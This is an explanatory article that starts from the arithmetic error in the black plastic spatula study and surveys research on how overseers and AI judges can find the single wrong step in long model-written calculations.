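# Finding one wrong step in a long chain of quantitative reasoning

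## A long calculation with one wrong number

A chain of quantitative reasoning is a series of calculations and inferences in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Engineers, economists and toxicologists have long used such chains. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, sometimes over hundreds of steps. If one step is wrong and everything after it follows correctly from the wrong result, the text still reads well, but the conclusion can be off by any amount. Researchers who study the oversight of AI systems want to know how a person who must act on the conclusion can find the wrong step without redoing the whole calculation. The problem is older than language models, and it still occurs when people do all the arithmetic, as in a well-documented case from 2024.

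### The black plastic calculation

In *From e-waste to living space*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Chemosphere*, Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder (2024) investigated whether recycling carries flame retardants from old electronics into black plastic household goods. Liu and Schreder work for the American advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, and Brandsma works for the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They screened 203 products for bromine, analysed those with more than 50 parts per million, and found flame retardants in 85% of the products they analysed. One of these chemicals was BDE-209 (decabromodiphenyl ether), which manufacturers once used widely in the casings of electronics.

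They also estimated how much BDE-209 a person would take in by cooking with contaminated utensils. For this they borrowed a formula from Kuang and colleagues (2018), in *Brominated flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils*, who had run simulated cooking experiments and measured how much flame retardant passed from utensils into hot oil. The result, as published, was 34,700 nanograms per day (a nanogram, ng, is a billionth of a gram). To give that number a meaning they needed something to set it against, and they chose the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A reference dose is an estimate of the daily intake that is likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. EPA's *Decabromodiphenyl ether (BDE-209)* (2008) gives it as 0.007 milligrams, or 7,000 ng, per kilogram of body weight per day. (The agency puts the uncertainty of such an estimate at perhaps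 an order of magnitude, which happens to be the size of the slip that follows.)

In numbered steps, the comparison runs like this:

1. A person who cooks with contaminated utensils takes in an estimated 34,700 ng of BDE-209 per day.
2. The reference dose is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight per day.
3. Take an adult who weighs 60 kg.
4. For that adult the reference dose is 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 ng per day.
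5. The estimated intake is 34,700 ÷ 42,000, or about 83%, of the reference dose.
6. So the intake approaches the reference dose.

Step 4 is wrong because 7,000 × 60 is 420,000, not 42,000. Steps 5 and 6 are right given step 4, since 34,700 is 83% of 42,000, and an intake at 83% of a limit does approach it. With the correct product, step 5 gives 8.3%, and step 6 no longer follows. The first *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) gives the correct product and changes the wording to say that the intake "remains an order of magnitude lower" than the reference dose.

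By then, the San Francisco Chronicle had told its readers "Yes, throw out your black spatula", and the Los Angeles Times and Salon had run similar pieces. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, noticed the missing zero and explained it in *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*. The authors sent the journal their correction on 26 November 2024, about eleven weeks after the paper went online. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic* (2024), could understand how reviewers missed the error "with all those zeros floating around". He found it harder to excuse the authors, and guessed that the wrong number had fitted their story too well for them to recheck it. Schwarcz also blamed the units. In micrograms the multiplication is 7 × 60, and people would be unlikely to write 42 instead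 of 420.

The authors wrote in the correction that their conclusion stood, and Liu told the National Post that the recommendations "remain the same". Toxic-Free Future's *Update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025) gives the reasoning: the study set out to learn whether flame retardants from electronics reach consumer products, it found that they do, and the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. Gelman replied that if the team had first published 8% and then learned that the true figure was 80%, they would hardly have called the recommendations unchanged. He thought the advice to an individual cook might survive the correction, but that a policy recommendation also carries a degree of urgency, which depends on magnitude.

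Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different conclusions. Step 4 doesn't affect the conclusion that the plastic contains the chemicals, but the conclusion that a cook's intake comes near the limit depends entirely on it. The finding was alarming because the intake seemed so close to the limit.

An earlier step in the calculation was also wrong. In July 2025 the journal published another *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2025), which reported that the authors had misread the formula behind the 34,700. The corrected intake is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900 ng per day. The 250,000 is the median level of BDE-209 in the contaminated utensils, in ng per gram, 0.117 is the share that passes into the oil, and 0.27 is the formula's remaining factor. The published intake was therefore more than four times too high, and the new one is just under 2% of the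 reference dose. Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* quotes Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, who says this version still contains errors.

So "one wrong number" is a simplification, and the six steps take the 34,700 as given. A reader can catch the fault in step 4 using only the six lines and some arithmetic, but finding the fault in step 1 requires going back to the formula of Kuang and colleagues. A reader who did so would have found a hint, because Kuang and colleagues had put the median exposure from cooking at 60 ng per day for all their brominated flame retardants together, though from a different set of utensils. Finding the fault in step 4 did not lead people to the one in step 1. In December 2024, Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* described the miscalculated limit accurately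 but told readers that the exposure estimate was still correct.

The affair also prompted The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative that Steve Newman started to find out how well language models can spot errors in scientific papers. The project's page describes the error as one "that even an AI reviewer could catch". That is probably true of 7,000 × 60, but it is less clear whether an AI reviewer could catch an error in a calculation a hundred times as long that a language model had written.

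### Chains, steps and judges

Engineers build a language model by training a program on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To write, the program predicts a word or a piece of a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from everything so far, including its own earlier output. If someone asks a model how 34,700 ng a day compares with the reference dose, it might reply only "close to the limit", or it might first write out something like the six steps. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*, or chain for short, and the reply at the end the *final answer*. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained further to write a long chain before it answers. On a hard problem the chain can run to many pages.

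A *step* is one unit of a written solution that makes a claim later units may use. Where one step ends and the next begins is a choice. Steps 2 to 4 above could be a single line ("for a 60 kg adult the reference dose is 42,000 ng per day"). Step 4 could also be two steps, one that correctly multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42 and one that puts back three zeros instead of four. Neither division is more correct, but they give different answers to "how many steps are wrong, and out of how many?"

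A *judge* is a model used to assess whether a solution is sound. It may be the same model that wrote the solution, given new instructions, or a different one. People use judges because models now write more than people can read.

Judges and people can check the answer or the argument. They check an answer by comparing it with something they already know or by testing it directly, for instance by substituting a solution back into its equation. This doesn't require reading the chain, and it works for exam questions, where somebody has the answer key. They check an argument by asking whether each step is true or follows from what came before.

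The two kinds of check can disagree. Suppose Liu and colleagues had also dropped a zero from the intake and written 3,470. Step 5 would then have read 3,470 ÷ 42,000, which is 8.3%. The published intake and the correct limit give the same ratio, so a check of the answer would have passed a calculation with two wrong numbers.

More often, there is no answer to check against. No table lists the ratio of spatula exposure to reference dose, which is why the researchers had to calculate it. People who commission a long calculation are usually in the same position, since they would not have commissioned it if they already had the answer. They can judge the result only by the argument and a rough sense of what is plausible.

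### How the odds fall with length

Six steps are easy to read. The simplest model of what happens in longer chains makes two assumptions: each step is right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened at the other steps, and the final answer is right only if every step is. Independent probabilities multiply, so a chain of *N* steps gives a right answer with probability

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^{N}.$$

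*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same result in terms of the error rate ε = 1 − *p*, and adds a bound. Because log(1 − ε) is at most −ε, the probability (1 − ε)^*N* is at most e^(−ε*N*). The probability of success therefore falls exponentially with length and depends mainly on the product of the error rate and the number of steps. Keeping the same probability of success over ten times as many steps requires roughly a tenth of the error rate, as the diagonals of this table show.

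| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A worker who gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step chain without an error only 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the chance of an error-free chain drops below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, all 100 steps are right about 90% of the time.

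Under the same model, a chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable has exactly one error about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. At 99.9%, it has exactly one about 9% of the time and two or more only about 0.5% of the time. So 58% of faulty chains contain a single error at 99% reliability, and 95% do at 99.9%. As steps become more reliable, faulty chains get rarer, and more of them have just one bad step, like the black plastic calculation. Under these assumptions, that step is equally likely to be anywhere in the chain, so a checker can't use position to find it.

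Neither assumption holds exactly. The first fails because errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The second is too strict, since two errors can cancel, as with the 3,470, and a wrong step that nothing later uses doesn't affect the answer. Also, *p* is undefined until someone decides what counts as a step. The formula is best taken as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect. The direction, at least, agrees with *LEAD* (2026), which describes accuracy falling rapidly on tasks with long sequences of steps, even when each step is simple.

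### What checking costs

An overseer is the person who has to act on the result, such as a regulator deciding whether to ban a product or an engineer deciding whether a beam will hold. Suppose the overseer has a chain of 100 steps and reason to think that one of them may be wrong. Redoing the calculation takes as much work as producing it did, and takes much longer if the overseer is a person and the author is a model. The model may have produced the chain in a few minutes, while a careful human reader who spends two minutes on each step needs more than three hours. An overseer who checks every chain this way gains little by giving the work to a model.

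Having a model redo the chain takes less work, but the second chain is as likely to contain an error as the first. If each is flawless 37% of the time and their errors are independent, both are flawless only about 13% of the time. When the final answers differ, the overseer learns that at least one chain contains an error, but not which chain or which step. Matching answers offer some reassurance, unless both chains contain the same mistake, as they would if two people misread the same formula in the same way and both arrived at 34,700.

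Checking only a fraction of the steps reduces the effort and the chance of finding an error in the same proportion. An overseer who picks ten of the hundred steps at random has a one in ten chance of catching a single error. In the black plastic case, a reader who knew which line to check could overturn step 6 with one multiplication, which takes a few seconds. The overseer needs a way to choose which steps to check, and choosing them has to take less work than the checks it saves.

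## What counts as the wrong step

An overseer looking for the wrong step has to know what would count as one, and even the six-line black plastic calculation allows several answers. If we accept the intake of 34,700 ng for now, step 4 (7,000 × 60 = 42,000) is a *false step*, meaning its claim would be untrue in any context. Step 5 divides correctly, but by the wrong limit.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake like the one in step 4 a native error, and a step like step 5, which is valid in itself but has at least one false premise, an accumulation error. The paper tells them apart by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. Step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3, step 5 on steps 1 and 4, and step 6 on step 5, so the missing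 zero carries through to steps 5 and 6.

Research groups differ on whether the calculation contains one wrong step or three. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but as correct if it only restates the argument so far. Annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which covers puzzles, mark an inherited mistake as a "cascading error".

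The *first error* is the earliest step that makes a false claim or does not follow from what came before. Here it is step 4, or step 1 for a reader who has the cooking formula and can see that 34,700 should be about 7,900.

Readers may notice an error only at a later step. Suppose a seventh step converted the limit back into a dose per kilogram: 42,000 ÷ 60 = 700 ng. A reader who had accepted step 4 might notice the error here, because step 2 gave 7,000. Step 7 would be the *exposure point*, the step at which an earlier error first becomes visible to a checker, although its own arithmetic is correct.

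Some errors do no damage. A *repaired error* is one that a later step corrects. If the line after step 4 had read "7 × 60 is 420, so the limit is 420,000 ng", step 4 would still be false, but everything after it could be right. A *harmless error* changes the result but not the decision. If step 4 had given 430,000 ng, the intake would have come out at 8.1% of the limit instead of 8.3%, and nobody would have acted differently. A *decisive error* is one whose correction would change the decision. The missing zero is decisive for a cook who would throw out a spatula at 83% of the limit but keep it at 8.3%.

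When the error is an *omission*, there is no false step to find. Suppose the same cook also takes in 400,000 ng a day from food and dust (an invented figure). Every line of a corrected calculation that puts the utensils at 8.3% of the reference dose would still be true, but the cook's total intake would be 434,700 ng a day, which exceeds the reference dose of 420,000 ng.

### Why benchmarks label the first error

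Researchers measure checkers with benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with known answers, and somebody has to decide what the known answer is. Much later work uses the 3,400 mathematics solutions that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected in *ProcessBench*. A checker receives a problem and a solution split into steps $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, and must return one index

$$i \in \{-1, 0, \dots, n-1\},$$

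where −1 means that every step is correct and any other value gives the position of the earliest error. The annotators, who had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, looked for four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands or misapplies an idea
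- completeness errors, where a missing condition or justification affects the solution's validity

They could also use their own judgement beyond this list, and they did not have to record which kind they had found.

Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable. If a step gets *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, the next steps may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number. Under this rule, a labeller doesn't have to decide whether step 5 of the black plastic calculation is wrong.

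Other researchers label the *prefix*, the solution up to a given step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that every extension of a chain containing an error inherits the error. The labels for the six lines are then sound, sound, sound, unsound, unsound, unsound, and the switch marks the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates errors this way, taking the first step at which the prefix's validity score drops below 0.5.

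The assumption fails when a solver corrects an earlier mistake. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models, which score each step of a solution. All the test solutions ended in the right answer, but some contained mistakes that the solver had later corrected. The best model marked 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones as correct. Another marked 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 27% of the repaired ones. Whether that is a failure depends on the definition, since a repaired solution does contain a first error. Yang and colleagues prefer to label every step. They count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

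First-error labels also leave out any second, independent mistake. A checker that traced the intake back to its formula and named step 1 would get full marks without reporting the missing zero in step 4.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (January 2026) use a narrower definition in *InT* because they want to rescue failed solutions. They ask a model to compare its own failed attempt with a reference solution, find the first *critical error* and write one replacement step. A critical error must be a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning, and the solution must not recover from it later. The repaired 42,000 would meet the first condition but not the second. Nobody can check the second condition until the chain is finished.

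In the paper's sample output, a model correctly identifies the critical error in a failed attempt but gives a confused reason. The error is the claim that an infinite sequence of integers with only finitely many distinct blocks of length 2,025 must eventually repeat. The model's explanation is that this is true only for sequences built from finitely many values (or under stronger conditions), yet its counterexample uses only two values, 0 and 1.

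The named step was also not always the only obstacle. On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, new continuations reached the right answer 0.0713% of the time with the named step left in and 0.0726% with it cut out. Substituting the replacement step, which sketches the way forward, raised the rate to 1.56%.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

Many checkers work forward, testing whether the problem and the steps already accepted support the next step, and mark the first step that fails as the error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that this step may come well after the real error. In one of their examples, a chain about a boy with type 1 diabetes goes wrong at step 2 with an unsupported causal claim, then reads plausibly until step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". (Beta cells produce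 insulin, and furosemide is a drug.) A forward checker marked step 5 as the error.

They give each step $b_i$ two yes-or-no values. *Incoming support*, $I_i$, is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support $b_i$. *Outgoing compatibility*, $O_i$, is 1 if $b_i$ provides a valid basis for the next step, $b_{i+1}$. The *mismatch set* contains the steps that pass the first test and fail the second:

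$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, i < n : I_i = 1,\ O_i = 0 \,\}.$$

An ideal forward checker stops at $\tau_{\text{seq}}$, the first step with $I_i = 0$. The paper's exposure point, $\tau_{\text{exp}}$, is the first step that either has $I_i = 0$ or belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. It is infinite if there is no such step. The paper's two theorems are that $\tau_{\text{exp}} \le \tau_{\text{seq}}$, sometimes strictly, and that no rule using only the incoming values can recover $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ for every chain.

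Both results follow almost immediately from the definitions. The exposure point is the minimum of a larger set, so it can't come later. The proof of the other theorem takes two chains in which every step has incoming support and gives one of them a mismatch at step 1. The chains have identical incoming values, but the exposure point is 1 for the chain with the mismatch and infinity for the other. This shows only that a quantity defined partly by $O$ cannot in general be calculated from $I$ alone. It doesn't show that forward checking misses the first error, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't locate the source. If "support" has its ordinary meaning, a chain in which every step has support contains no error, so an alarm at step 1 would be false.

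In the six-line example, suppose the problem supplies the 34,700, the 7,000 and the 60. Steps 1 to 3 then have incoming support and step 4 does not, so the first error is at $\tau_{\text{seq}} = 4$. A forward checker that makes no mistakes must find it, because the first error is defined as the earliest step that lacks support. The outgoing test puts the exposure point at step 3, one line too early, because the 60 kg adult is not a valid basis for a limit of 42,000 and so $O_3 = 0$. On a strict reading, the exposure point is step 1, because an intake of 34,700 ng is not a basis for a statement about the EPA's reference dose. The same would be true of the corrected calculation. The test compares only neighbouring steps, so it misses that step 5 uses step 1, a link that the premise graph of Mukherjee and colleagues would record. The outgoing test also can't detect the misread formula behind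 the 34,700, because dividing the wrong intake by the limit is as valid a step as dividing the right one.

What survives is a practical argument about checkers that do make mistakes. A checker that let 42,000 through at step 4 would get another chance at the imaginary step 7, where 700 clashes with 7,000, and could work back from there. Wang and colleagues built a method for this called PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin), which uses existing language models without further training:

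1. A model applies the incoming and outgoing tests to each step.
2. Where they disagree, it splits the two neighbouring steps into smaller ones and tests again, which should remove some false alarms.
3. It draws up a shortlist of up to five suspects from the whole chain, including the earliest step still under suspicion.
4. It rewrites each suspect and tests whether the new version fits the steps around it.
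5. It picks the likeliest source in the light of those tests.

With four language models, PRO located the wrong step in 68% to 81% of the faulty chains among 400 grade-school solutions from *ProcessBench*. GoV, a forward-only checker, did so in 68% to 80%. PRO's largest gain was from 71% to 77%, or 12 of 207 faulty chains, but with that model it passed 91% of the sound chains, compared with 97% for GoV. On medical chains with planted errors, PRO's gains were larger, at 8 to 15 percentage points, but it also raised more false alarms than GoV with every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged just over half of the sound chains.

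The best evidence for the idea comes from an arithmetic task with adjustable problem size. PRO scored slightly below GoV on the smallest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) and well above it on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%), as would be expected if errors travel further in longer chains. That comparison used only one model. A separate test on the grade-school solutions used another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing the outgoing test cut PRO's accuracy on faulty chains from 68% to 59%, and removing the final comparison of suspects cut it to 45%. GoV also reached 68% with that model, without using an outgoing test.

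### How far experts agree

Scoring any of these methods requires knowing where the error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models write 237 solutions, in numbered steps, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They defined the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They chose this rule to avoid a further, less reliable judgement about which mistake mattered more. In one example from their guide for annotators, step 2 has a body released from height 2*R* when the problem gives *R*, and the solution then uses 2*R* consistently. Step 2 is the first error, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number.

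Annotators found it hard to identify the first false claim. In a pilot where six annotators labelled 18 solutions, pairs agreed on 93.0% of judgements about whether the final answer was right, 85.9% about whether there was an error, and only 43.4% about the exact step. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised the last figure to 64.3%. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, and the pilot led to a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

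For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Independently, two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated the labels for all 237. On the solutions that both covered, the human and AI labels agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. Where both marked a wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

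Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution with the help of a reference solution, and added more experts until three agreed or five had tried. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, and about 30% dropped out in the process. Even among the solutions that remained in the hardest subset, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. Discarding disagreements makes the benchmark's labels cleaner, but leaves out many of the cases that divided the experts, so checkers are not tested on them.

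Annotators agree more about the wrong step when they review runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the step containing the critical error, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 on one set of runs and 0.67 on a set with longer runs and more code. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports 0.73. Correcting the 51.4% for chance in a similar way gives about 0.43. The gap is probably due in part to failed software tests, which give annotators a fixed place to start. Annotators for *CodeTracer* began at the failing test and traced each problem back to the step that caused it. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* also had suggestions from models, which may have made their choices more similar.

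### When there is no single wrong step

Of the 237 physics solutions, 154 reached the right answer, but 24 of those contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these 24 by the error's role.

| Role of the error | Chains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | The solution gives a matrix rank as 1, then calculates the correct value several steps later |
| A side claim that the answer did not need | 7 | The solution misdescribes a wave's phase, but the question asks for its amplitude |
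| A slip in calculation that left the answer unchanged | 7 | A wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, appears twice and cancels |
| A substantive failure in the supporting argument | 2 | The solution explains why a violin's amplitude falls, but the question concerns its frequency, which also falls |

In the other substantive failure, a wrong step left the count correct only because of where the cut-off fell. The task was to count how many of a physical model's eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) lie below 14. The solution included an argument that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count was right. With a cut-off of 11.8, the same argument would have produced a wrong count, because it would have included both eigenvalues or neither when only one lies below the cut-off.

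So in 22 of the 24 chains, finding the first error would not have revealed a failure in the argument for the answer. This proportion is weak evidence about errors in general, because errors in chains with right answers are bound to be mostly harmless. The researchers did not sort the 83 chains with wrong answers this way, and an overseer without an answer key can't tell which group a chain belongs to. Flawed steps also occur in solutions with right answers outside physics. In *ProcessBench*, the share of right-answer solutions with a flawed step rises from 3.5% for grade-school problems to 51.8% in the hardest subset.

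The location of the first error sometimes depends on the labeling rules. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its support is incomplete. If the causal claim at step 2 of the diabetes chain is only unsupported, then under Yeadon and colleagues' rule the first error is at step 5, which is the answer that Wang and colleagues mark as wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, records an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so it would not count a false claim made while exploring, although Yeadon and colleagues would.

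In other cases the chain doesn't show which step is wrong. Suppose the black plastic calculation had said "take an adult who weighs 60 kg" and then multiplied 7,000 by 70. If the problem gives no weight, either line could be the mistake. Under the first-error rule, the multiplication counts as the wrong step only because it comes later and conflicts with the 60 kg already stated.

The real calculation had two errors, the misread formula and the missing zero, and whether each is decisive depends on whether the other has been corrected. As published, the intake was 83% of the reference dose. Restoring the zero alone gives 8.3%, correcting the formula alone gives 19%, and doing both gives just under 2%. For a regulator who would act at half the reference dose, either correction changes the decision, and once one is made, the other does not affect it. For a regulator who would act at a tenth,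 only the missing zero is decisive, because correcting the formula alone still leaves the intake at 19%.

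## How errors arise and accumulate in long calculations

When a language model calculates in text, it writes numbers the same way it writes words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. Some models write numbers a digit at a time, so a result of 420,000 takes six choices, and any of them can be wrong.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. Most of its errors were in the hundreds digit, perhaps because the model has to write that digit first, before dealing with any carry from the right.

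A model can also reach the right number and then miscopy it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, and counted 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while following a simple procedure in text, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model missed a detail changed in the question and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model makes a similar mistake in a long calculation when it applies a standard formula to a case that the formula doesn't cover.

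Other slips involve units or missing cases. Someone who reads the EPA's limit of 0.007 milligrams as 0.007 micrograms makes it a thousand times too low. A case goes missing when someone solves *x*² = 9 and continues with only *x* = 3, leaving out *x* = −3.

None of this affects the surrounding wording. The model produces "for that adult the reference dose is" and the number after it by the same process, and 42,000 fits the sentence as well as 420,000 does. The finished text doesn't show how probable each digit was. The model then predicts the next line from text that contains 42,000, and it will probably use that number because calculations usually continue from the latest result.

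### Errors that lead to more errors

The independent-steps model assumes that a late step is as reliable as an early one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each conversation turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

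The researchers first ran the task on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of a flawless run would not fall below half until turn 69, so Qwen3-32B's average accuracy must have been about 95% or lower. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Carrying forward a wrong total can't explain this fall, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported.

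The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1 because of the added length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but errors in the history made them worse too. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a series of wrong totals makes another wrong total likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* had reported more errors after a wrong step than after a correct one, but that could mean only that hard steps come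 in groups. Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors deliberately, so the errors must have caused the further decline.

By contrast, Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when every total was right. This may be because their further training rewards right answers over likely continuations, or because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier totals, which they didn't need because all the words and their numbers were still in the conversation. A step in the middle of a long derivation often has only the previous step to work from, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to earlier errors within a single chain.

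Telling the Gemma3 models to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but they reached their text limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck itself.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of numbers that a model could look up and add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models could not handle more than six numbers. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to about one in 540. The independent-steps formula is still useful for such comparisons, but a value of *p* measured on short tasks can be far too optimistic for long ones.

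### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by contrast, tried to make each step independent of the others. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

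Each call to their model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, covered one move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It did not see the rest of the history, so there were no earlier mistakes for it to continue. The system sampled answers to the same step until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Suppose a sample is right with probability *p*, above one half, so that the odds against it are *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

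$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1 + r^{k}},$$

and all *s* steps are right with this probability raised to the power *s*. At 99% accuracy per sample, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a flawless million-step run, and a lead of four gives 99%. At 99.9%, a lead of three is enough for 99.9%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method is affordable at this length.

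Voting is practical only if the steps are small. If each call covers *m* moves instead of one, two samples support each other only if they match on all *m*, and most long samples contain an error and match no other sample. The researchers' cost formula includes a factor of 1/*p*^(*m*−1), where *p* is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, this factor is about 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000. A program must also be able to tell whether two votes agree, which it can do here because each step has a known starting position and one short answer.

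With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of text), because they were more likely to be wrong. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers and about one in ten for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because some errors were not independent. When the researchers kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would predict. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

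Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma3 12B with its running total. Every vote in their set-up followed the same long history, so the votes probably had more mistakes in common.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, but people who commission a calculation often need the model to do both. Voting also works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. It would probably have corrected 7,000 × 60 = 42,000, but if most samples misread the cooking formula in the same way, the misreading would win the vote. Voting takes at least three calls per step, which is more work than redoing the calculation once. It is a way to avoid errors, but an overseer could also use the record of disputed votes to decide which steps to check first.

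### Correct parts and a wrong whole

Splitting a task into small steps helps only if the model can combine the steps as well as do each one. In the running-total experiment, models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

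*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap in 354 harder mathematics problems. A stronger model divided each problem into intermediate questions, or milestones. Six models then tried each milestone separately. They also tried the whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the milestones and their answers. A model had a *composition gap* on a problem if it solved each milestone at least once in eight tries but never solved the whole problem, even when given the milestone answers. This happened on 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model.

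That figure overstates how often composition fails. When the researchers removed cases that a judge attributed to faulty grading or formatting, 24–37% remained, and in some of those the list of milestones left out a necessary connecting step. The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B all the intermediate answers for 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures by another model. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the problems at least once, and five of the 18 had defective reference answers. The figure is also higher because the researchers had kept only problems on which an initial model solved the parts but failed the whole.

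A model can still fail to combine correct intermediate results. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight tries, but when it was given both answers, it failed the whole problem in all eight tries. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem in six of eight tries. An overseer who checks the intermediate results of a failed solution like Qwen3-8B's one by one could find them all correct, because the error would be in how the solution combines them.

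### Where models compute and where they check

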